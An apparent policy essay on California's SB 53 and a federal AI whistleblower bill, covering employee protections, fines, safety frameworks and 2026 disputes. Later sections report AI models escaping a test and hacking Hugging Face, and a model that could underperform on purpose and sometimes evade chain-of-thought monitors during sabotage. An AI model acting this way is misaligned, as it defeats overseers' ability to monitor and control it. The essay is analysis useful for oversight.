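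The second item covers the legal gap, and the third covers poor protection of model weights, even if no one has stolen them. People could report these problems to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a superior at work. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would only have to act in good faith. The bill's wording is a little stricter, since it refers to conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be one of these problems.

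An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A successful employee would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer on $400,000 a year who spent 18 months out of work would receive $1.2 million in back pay, plus interest. No contract, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's, could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the dispute into private arbitration.

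Market-oriented critics have some reason to worry about the bill's breadth. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it defines AI broadly enough to cover many ordinary business systems, though it excludes common products, such as word processors, that only contain AI as a component. Employers would also have to guess what counts as an appropriate response to a danger. But these rules apply only after an employer punishes someone for speaking up, so the bill requires no filings from a company that doesn't retaliate and poses little risk to it.

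In June 2025, 22 organizations wrote to the chairman of the Senate's health, education and labor committee in support of the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later, the bill was still in that committee. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists six cosponsors at that point, only one of them among the committee's 23 members. The House would also have to pass either its companion bill, which LegiPlex's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* identifies as H.R. 3460, or the Senate's version. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless one is enacted first.

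In the meantime, employees have had to rely on state law. In December 2025 whistleblower organizations signed a letter, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), opposing any federal preemption of state AI laws. They feared that Congress would override the states' safeguards for employees. Preemption could cancel California's protections before Congress provides any of its own.

### What SB 53 protects

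SB 53 gives its strongest protection to covered employees, which it defines as people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to AGORA's copy of the law, they may report violations of SB 53's disclosure rules. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem.

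Nobody yet knows exactly which employees SB 53 protects, so employees have to guess whether they are covered before they decide to report a danger. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. It might also cover all information security staff, because this part of the law counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes loss of property. The company's own duty to report a theft begins only when somebody is hurt. A court might instead limit the definition to the few people who work on catastrophic risk.

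The table compares how the two measures would treat some typical reports. In every row the employee's belief is reasonable, and in all but the last the report goes to the authorities.

| Report | California, since January 2026 | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| A safety tester warns that a model could help kill thousands, though its release breaks no law | Protected | Protected if the company has not responded appropriately |
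| A salesperson gives the same warning | Probably not protected | Protected on the same condition |
| A salesperson reports that the company skipped a test promised in its safety framework | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected only if skipping it also left a serious danger unaddressed |
| An outside contractor reports the skipped test | Probably not protected | The same as for the salesperson |
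| A safety tester warns of a legal but dangerous practice that might kill 20 people | Probably not protected | Protected if the company has not responded appropriately |
| A safety tester gives the warning to a newspaper | No express protection | No express protection |

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously through an internal channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. At least every three months, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This makes it harder for managers to suppress a complaint or for directors to claim later that they never heard of it.

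Anonymous reports may still be easy to trace. If a company limits the channel to 30 safety staff and a report describes an experiment that three of them ran, the company could easily find its author. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a company to look. It also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed her.

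The law gives employees better remedies than its small fines might suggest. Suppose a developer dismisses a covered employee a month after she writes to the attorney general, and says she had been missing deadlines. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Meanwhile, she can ask a court for temporary relief, and the judge must consider whether her dismissal will deter her colleagues from speaking up. The company cannot suspend that relief by appealing. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

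The Labor Code caps the state's penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so any deterrence will come from employees' lawsuits.

SB 53 would have settled only part of the OpenAI dispute. A frontier developer may no longer use a contract to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, and taking away the employee's shares for doing so would probably count as retaliation. But the 2024 agreement restricted public criticism, which SB 53 doesn't mention. The law also doesn't mention former employees, whom the federal bill names.

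### The September amendments

The final wording was narrower than Senator Scott Wiener's original proposal. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between September 2 and September 5 replaced dozens of lines and limited the new protection to covered employees. Bommasani and colleagues had advised covering contractors and other third parties. AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior, and they may see a problem before permanent staff do.

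Some early supporters were unhappy. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger was large enough to report. Luskin (2025) also criticized the result in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credited the law for its internal reporting channel and for making companies tell employees about their rights.

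Wiener did not explain the changes. Shortly after the bill passed, he told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details, and his office later declined to say who had taken part in the negotiations. Gandhi said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Letters in the legislature's files show that opponents had objected strongly to the earlier protections. Industry pressure is therefore the most likely explanation, although this evidence doesn't prove which company asked for which words.

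Wiener defended the outcome as "a very bold new step" because the law protects people who report unsafe practices that may be legal. The Public Press correctly replied that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways had for years protected both employees and contractors who make such reports. New York's general law is another precedent.

However, SB 53 does protect warnings given before harm occurs. The newspaper concluded otherwise by treating the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened, as a list of what employees may report. In the statute, that list determines which employees are covered. Those employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and a risk is by definition something that hasn't happened yet. When the newspaper asked Wiener about this in November, he correctly said he thought the protection applied "before or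 after" harm.

Rosenberg's objection still partly applies. An employee needs only reasonable cause to fear a disaster, but that disaster must be large enough to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. The harm must also come from a single incident, so hundreds of separate deaths caused by one faulty model might not count. These limits make sense for deciding which dangers a company must plan for, but much less sense for deciding when an engineer may safely talk to the attorney general, because she usually knows that something is wrong long before she knows how many people it could kill.

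### Signs of use in 2026

The public cannot yet tell how often employees have used the new protections. Their reports are confidential, and the attorney general's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Even then, a low number could mean that companies behaved well or that employees were afraid to report.

Some employees have objected more publicly. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned openly in one week of February 2026. By October, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). These employees were evidently less afraid to speak than the four anonymous OpenAI employees of 2024, but resignations and campaigns seldom give officials the detail that a confidential report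 can.

The most prominent retaliation claim of 2026 concerns events before SB 53 took effect. In June, Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it and its parent SpaceX in a California court. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's allegation that Musk expected proper safety testing but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted it. Kim says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. By the time he sued, Kim had become president of the Center for AI Safety.

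The complaint shows how the older law shapes such a case. Kim says that xAI's chatbot Grok was dangerous, and also that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. A covered employee whom a frontier developer dismissed in 2026 for warning about such weapons could rely on the danger itself, without having to argue that it would lead to unlawful acts.

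## The argument that disclosure alone changes little

Some people who welcomed SB 53 doubted that it would prevent a catastrophe. In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the law "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate" as a model for Congress, and noted that Governor Newsom himself had said the bill "does a little, not enough". *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a harsher essay from Stanford Law School in January 2026, said that such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl, "but it would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight".

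These critics accepted disclosure but objected to stopping there. They gave several arguments for going further, two of which are in tension with each other.

### A company may promise very little

ARI's main complaint was that nothing in SB 53 prevents a large developer from publishing a framework that says, in effect, that it does nothing about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk unimportant. The company would then comply by continuing to do nothing. If a developer discovered that a model already on sale posed a serious catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk unless its own framework did. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, gave much the same description of the legal minimum to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, saying that a company has to adopt a safety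 plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it until it chooses another.

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, told Transformer in 2025 that most of the plans companies had written voluntarily were "inadequate, barely better than nothing". Making such a plan legally binding makes the company more likely to follow it but does not improve the plan itself.

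ARI wanted a minimum standard and preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safety protocols and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also wanted a federal agency that could turn good industry practice into binding standards and change which companies and incidents a law covers, since Congress may take years to amend a law that everyone agrees is out of date. ARI was less worried about keeping California's law current, because the state's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend it.

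Defenders of SB 53 can reply that somebody would first have to decide which precautions are reasonable, and that the fight over SB 1047 showed how little agreement there was. Companies might also treat an official minimum as all they need to do. Brookings described California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. In the meantime, the companies' promises are legally binding. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that all covered models would be "legally held to this standard", although each company sets its own.

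Negligence law offers a better reply, because it requires a developer to take reasonable care whatever it has promised in its framework. Suppose four of the five largest developers publish promises to have outside experts test whether their models can help make weapons, and the fifth promises nothing. If the fifth company's model later contributes to an attack, the victims can cite the other four promises in court as evidence that such testing is normal. Publication therefore helps courts enforce a rough minimum based on industry practice. But that minimum will be low if the whole industry promises little, and a court will apply it only after somebody has been hurt.

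Outside experts could test ARI's argument by grading the frameworks every year with the companies' names removed. If the weakest frameworks improved, publicity would seem to be working without a legal minimum. If they stayed weak for several years, and the companies behind them kept their customers and investors and lost no lawsuits, ARI would be right.

### Promises that can lead to fines

Before 2026, an ambitious safety policy brought a developer good publicity and little legal risk. Under SB 53, developers can be fined for not following their own policies. Because they can't be fined for breaking promises they never made, the law may encourage them to promise less.

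The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This finding alone doesn't show how much of the change was due to California's AI law and how much to competition, which had also become fiercer.

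On February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced the Responsible Scaling Policy it had first published in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy dropped that commitment. It also moved a security standard, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

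Anthropic did not cite the law as a reason, though the timing looks suspicious. It argued that if it stopped while its competitors continued, less responsible companies would take the lead. One executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also admitted that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher danger level, since doing so would have triggered expensive precautions or a pause. This is close to the critics' argument, but the incentive came from the policy and would have existed without SB 53.

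It was also unclear whether California could enforce the pause commitment. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and Anthropic (2026) called the Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when announcing the February change.

Anthropic's changes to its promises are better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gave, and they seem to reflect fear of rivals more than fear of fines. A company worried about fines should remove its precise promises, even the least burdensome ones, because a prosecutor can easily prove that it broke them. If it is worried about rivals instead, it should remove the most burdensome promises and can keep the others. Anthropic removed the pause and the strictest security, probably its most burdensome promises. It kept a precise but much less burdensome one, a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its main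 procedures, and added another, a report on overall risk every three to six months.

Still, the use of two documents gives the critics some support. Anthropic put its most ambitious aims in a public roadmap and said they were not "hard commitments". If other developers do the same, the public will hear about one set of plans while the state enforces another. SB 53 limits this tactic by banning false statements, in any document, about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company could not safely claim in a voluntary policy to have a safeguard that didn't exist, but it could describe a safeguard it hoped to have one day.

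A vague promise may cause more trouble than a withdrawn one, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. When OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

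OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

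A company that writes its own rules can also interpret them, and may do so on the day it releases a model. But a small watchdog was able to compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report within days and allege a violation of state law. Before January, it could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word. If a court reads ambiguous passages against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts, vague promises will become much less attractive. But if the attorney general never brings such a case, companies will learn that vague promises protect them.

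### Eight minutes of revenue

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which the Stanford essay warned "may prove trivial" to the companies concerned. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

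Whether a fine deters a company depends more on what the company gains by breaking a promise than on its total revenue. Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size has promised three weeks of outside testing before each release, and expects its new model to raise revenue by 1 percent. Skipping the tests would bring in about $39 million in extra revenue. Some of that would go on computing costs, but a $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision even if the company were certain to pay it. A court would have to find about 39 separate violations for the fines to cancel the gain.

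Raising the fine would also change which promises companies make. Suppose the same developer has not yet promised the tests. It thinks the publicity from promising them would be worth $5 million, and sees a 20 percent chance that a rival will make the three-week delay cost it $39 million. With a maximum fine of $1 million, it will make the promise, break it if the rival appears, and pay the fine. With a maximum fine of $100 million, it would keep any promise it made, because the delay would cost less than the fine. But the promise would then cost $7.8 million on average, more than the publicity is worth, so the company would not make it.

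The complaint that fines are too small conflicts with the complaint that they frighten companies into promising less, because a fine too small to make a company keep a promise is also too small to deter it from making one. Larger fines would make promises more reliable, but companies would probably make fewer of them unless the law also set a minimum.

Losing some promises might not matter much. In the example, the public loses only a promise that the company would have broken as soon as keeping it became expensive. Williams and Freund reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. They disliked the new policy at first, and still worried that it made dangerous releases more likely and that other companies would copy it. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy let it relax its precautions if competitors did not match them. On balance, they preferred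 that Anthropic be honest about those limits rather than make commitments it would not keep.

Defenders also argue that the fine is only part of what a dishonest company risks. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta's complaint describes OpenAI's promises about safety and security as deceptive and cites the company's own published research. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

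The penalties in that case are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. But Bonta also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). For a company of OpenAI's size, either order could hurt far more than a $1 million fine. Xinhua says the suit rests on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so SB 53 doesn't deserve much credit for it. SB 53 does require companies to make more public statements about safety, and any that prove false can become evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell staff to say nothing about catastrophic risk beyond what the law requires.

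Investors and insurers might add to the pressure. The Stanford essay described and then rejected the theory that once information is public, "markets will punish bad actors by withdrawing capital and customers". If a developer ignored its framework, an investor might sell for fear of lawsuits, and an insurer might raise the developer's premiums. The theory is more plausible where a disaster would fall partly on the company than where strangers would bear nearly all of it. Economists could test it by studying share prices after credible allegations of a breach, as Hamilton did with polluting factories. The most convincing evidence would be a developer that finished a promised test while a rival released its model first.

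### Nobody whose job it is to act

The Stanford essay's other main objection was that SB 53 creates no body to investigate reported concerns and gives injured people no right to sue under it. Enforcement depends entirely on the attorney general, who also handles consumer protection, antitrust, the environment and civil rights. ARI added that the attorney general would have to rely on journalists, employees' tips and suspicion, so the state would probably catch only fairly egregious violations. The law also gives nobody emergency powers. ARI wanted federal experts to have the authority to act if they learned that a catastrophe was about to happen.

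Suppose a developer skips a test it promised in its framework, and criminals then use its model to attack a hospital, which loses $5 million. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the broken promise, but the hospital would get none of it. The hospital would have to bring its own negligence claim and prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness contributed to the attack. The framework would help prove carelessness, because the developer had written in it that the test was a sensible precaution, but it would be little help in showing what the test would have found.

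The essay's historical evidence is weaker than its legal analysis. Its examples are that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These are good evidence that disclosure doesn't solve a problem completely, but they don't show that it achieves nothing. The crash and obesity might have been worse without it, and the better studies of companies and factories did find some effects.

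California also had an official who could act, Attorney General Bonta. Hirst and Hossain report that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. After the Hugging Face attack, he opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued about four months after the attack, which is fairly quick for a case of this kind.

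One allegation in the suit supports both the critics and the defenders. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If that is correct, roughly two thirds of the incidents came to light only because an official had the power to ask. Disclosure alone would have left a badly misleading picture, as the critics feared. But the investigation did take place, and the suit gave the public a count it had not had before.

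Private groups have not waited for a right to sue under SB 53. On November 12, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The courts may dismiss the case.

The dispute over redress depends on what starts an investigation and how it ends. SB 53 gives the attorney general useful information if he opens cases because of something in a company's framework or incident report, but mostly doesn't if every case starts with a leak or a victim. Even state lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law. Courts will also have to decide whether a victim can prove negligence by showing that a company broke its own framework. Winning damages that way would largely answer the essay's complaint about redress, even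 though the money would come through an older area of law.

### A warning with no time to use it

Disclosure could work as intended and still come too late. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI safety at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told Transformer in 2025 that companies would probably break their own safety policies, "at least in spirit", if AI became highly dangerous within a few years. She feared they would not have time to prepare the necessary precautions. Stein-Perlman agreed, noting that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security that AGI would require by 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted AGI would arrive. An honest report from such a company would show that it was not ready, but would not reduce the danger.

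Anthropic's new policy suggests that this argument has some merit. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that the company's existing security measures had taken a lot of work to build and that the strictest standard under discussion was not yet possible. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless. That judgment is somewhat harsh, because Anthropic kept the precautions it already had.

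OpenAI told the public in February 2026 that one of its models might help cause serious harm through hacking, and its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Everybody had five months' notice of the general danger, but that was not enough to make OpenAI's own tests secure.

The usual reply is that disclosure gives other people time to act, even if the developer does not. Transformer argued that biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately if a model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could then screen orders more carefully without waiting for the developer to cooperate, just as hospitals can fix their software after a warning about hacking. Outsiders may also notice mistakes that the developer missed. OpenAI's tests failed to catch the change that made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, and Transformer suggested that external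 experts might have caught it.

This reply depends on early, detailed disclosures. An independent analyst who studied OpenAI's published tests of o1-preview could not tell whether the model met the company's definition of high biological risk, and was not sure that OpenAI could tell either. Peter Wildeford wanted companies to disclose dangerous abilities soon after noticing them. California's SB 53 instead requires a public report when a model is released, so a hospital may learn of a new danger on the same day as criminals do. The reply therefore works better for the early announcements that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024 than for SB 53.

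Researchers could settle much of this by comparing how much warning people get with how much they need. If hospitals typically take six months to fix a type of software flaw, four months' notice will protect the faster ones, and notice on release day will protect almost none. If people repeatedly used companies' reports to prepare, that would be good evidence against the claim that disclosure only reveals the problem.

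Defenders also argue that disclosure can lead to stricter law over time. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University as saying that more transparency was among the AI policy ideas "with the most consensus behind it". That consensus made a first law possible, but critics feared that legislators would then see no need for further laws.

OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Even so, it suggests that news of a real danger can change what a powerful company is willing to accept. But the news came from an attack that Hugging Face detected itself and that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047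 would have covered it. To show that compulsory disclosure leads to better law, its defenders need an example of legislators changing a rule because of something a company was required to tell them. Their first good opportunity will come in 2027, when the state must begin publishing yearly summaries of incidents.

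## 2026: the first year of published frameworks and reports

Developers were publishing safety frameworks for more than two years before California's SB 53 required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, traces the idea to the group's own 2023 proposal. The paper lists twelve developers that had published a framework by the time Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. Some, such as the South Korean company Naver and the small startup Magic, were never the law's main targets. Anyone who credits SB 53 for a document has to show that the company wouldn't have published it anyway.

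### Frameworks written for the law

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on December 19, 2025, becoming the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. The framework also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety plan under the European Union's code of practice.

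Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept its older voluntary policy alongside the new document. It calls that policy, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach.

The two compliance frameworks cover similar dangers. Both deal with cyberattacks, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with loss of control over a model. Anthropic adds sabotage by AI. OpenAI adds harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention. Both companies also sort models into tiers according to what they can do. OpenAI's tiers, in simplified form, are these:

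| Danger | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Offers what public sources offer, or some help with known methods | Lets small groups attack on a much larger scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or does all the work itself |
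| Loss of control | Falls short of experts on complex tasks; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring | Surpasses the best experts, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

For its second biological tier, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents developers from excusing a dangerous model by pointing out that rivals already sell one, as they could if the baseline moved forward every year.

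OpenAI also treats its test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may get more out of it than testers did. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may act as though the model has.

The framework is much less definite about the safeguards that each tier requires. Instead of listing them, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards, and that word occurs more than a dozen times in the document. OpenAI set no tiers for manipulation, and it describes the tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. The remaining commitments vary in how easily an outsider could tell if OpenAI broke them.

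| Subject | What OpenAI committed to | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Holding back a model if the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels" | Very little, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| Internal use | Applying the framework "in some cases", to the risk that a model gets around oversight | Only what OpenAI chooses to publish |
| Outside experts | Nothing firm; OpenAI "may solicit" their advice | Whether a report mentions any |
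| Reports | Publishing details of its risk assessments when a model launches | Whether the details are there |
| Changes | Publishing material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Whether the text has changed |
| Redactions | Nothing beyond its duties under the law | Only what OpenAI describes having removed |

Anthropic's yearly outside review is a firmer commitment, but it is part of the company's voluntary policy. OpenAI promised to reconsider its reports on its most capable models every six months, but only for models subject to European law. California does not clearly require either of these stronger commitments.

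### What OpenAI reported about Astra

Reports on individual models contained more evidence than the frameworks did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, the day the model was released, disclosed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

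OpenAI considered Astra better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But it was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

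A company that only wanted to look good would have left this finding out. It is useful beyond OpenAI because it suggests, as OpenAI itself concluded, that developers can't rely on reading a model's reasoning to keep it under control. The card also describes how OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted the model's internal use until it had passed alignment tests, and paused work that didn't meet the new safeguards. SB 53 would have let OpenAI share its assessments of internal use only with the state.

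OpenAI had to correct the first version of the card. On September 9, it deleted a chart comparing models and added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests didn't prove the model reliable in other settings. Two weeks later, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. A public log lists these changes, which is good practice, but people who read the card on release day got a more confident account than those who read it at the end of the month.

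On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to Sam Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of earlier failures. Blumenthal was also troubled by reports that Astra was "even less auditable and more prone to deception". The card supports the claim about auditability fairly well. The claim about deception is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, but that finding came from OpenAI's own tests, and the company acknowledged that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

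Other important information came out in ways that SB 53 doesn't require. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. Legislators deciding whether to require such monitoring would want that figure, but the law doesn't require companies to disclose the overhead of their safety measures. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reported that in late September OpenAI dropped the release of a newer Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization. California's rules didn't require OpenAI to explain the decision.

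### The Midas Project's two complaints

The Midas Project made a second complaint against OpenAI in September, following one in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. The February complaint concerned whether that model could work independently for long periods, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had judged that it could not. According to Nolan, The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The rankings gave reasonable grounds for suspicion, but nobody outside OpenAI could examine the group's judgment.

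The second complaint required less inside knowledge. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released three major models since publishing its new framework: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a risk tier for any category, or had a section corresponding to one. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project pointed out has no category for loss of control.

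OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, that the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its work on the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how this work fitted the legal requirements. These statements do not explain why the tiers were missing.

The alleged breach depends on two duties under SB 53. A large developer must follow its own framework, and its reports must include the results of risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" that framework, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). OpenAI wrote in its framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. If OpenAI did this for Astra, it owed the public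 a summary of the result; otherwise, it appears to have departed from its framework.

OpenAI has a plausible defense, though it hasn't made it in these terms. In the framework, OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and never promises to publish a tier number. The law requires a summary of the assessment, which could appear under any heading. OpenAI might therefore argue that the long discussion of alignment and monitoring in Astra's system card was its summary of the loss-of-control assessment. Forlini describes the framework as promising a tier in all four categories, but this overstates the commitment, because OpenAI never defined tiers for manipulation.

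The omission matters much more for loss of control than for cyber. The card's description of a "Critical" cyber model nearly matches the framework's third cyber tier, so a reader who compared the two would know where Astra belonged. For loss of control, a model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection" by various methods. OpenAI reported that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance and could "sometimes" slip sabotage past monitors. An outsider can't tell whether that was reliable enough, and OpenAI should have explained its judgment on that point.

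The Midas Project needed only two public documents to make its case, but it could not see whether OpenAI's advisers had assigned tiers in private, what evidence they had considered, or what the company had told the state about internal use. An employee could have reported this information to the attorney general, who could also have demanded the records.

Watchdogs in this position will be better at catching omissions than mistakes. If OpenAI had written "Tier 1" beside loss of control without good evidence, the Midas Project would have had a harder case to make than it did when the entry was blank. The Chamber of Progress complained in 2025 that SB 53 punished missing paperwork. That complaint is partly right here, because the company most exposed to an allegation may be the one with the worst paperwork rather than the most dangerous model.

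More access doesn't solve the problem if the company controls that access. METR questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a separate, voluntary report on the risk of losing control of AI. One of its evaluators wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared the exercise to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the occupants whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff vetted the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a few people at METR could see everything it had collected.

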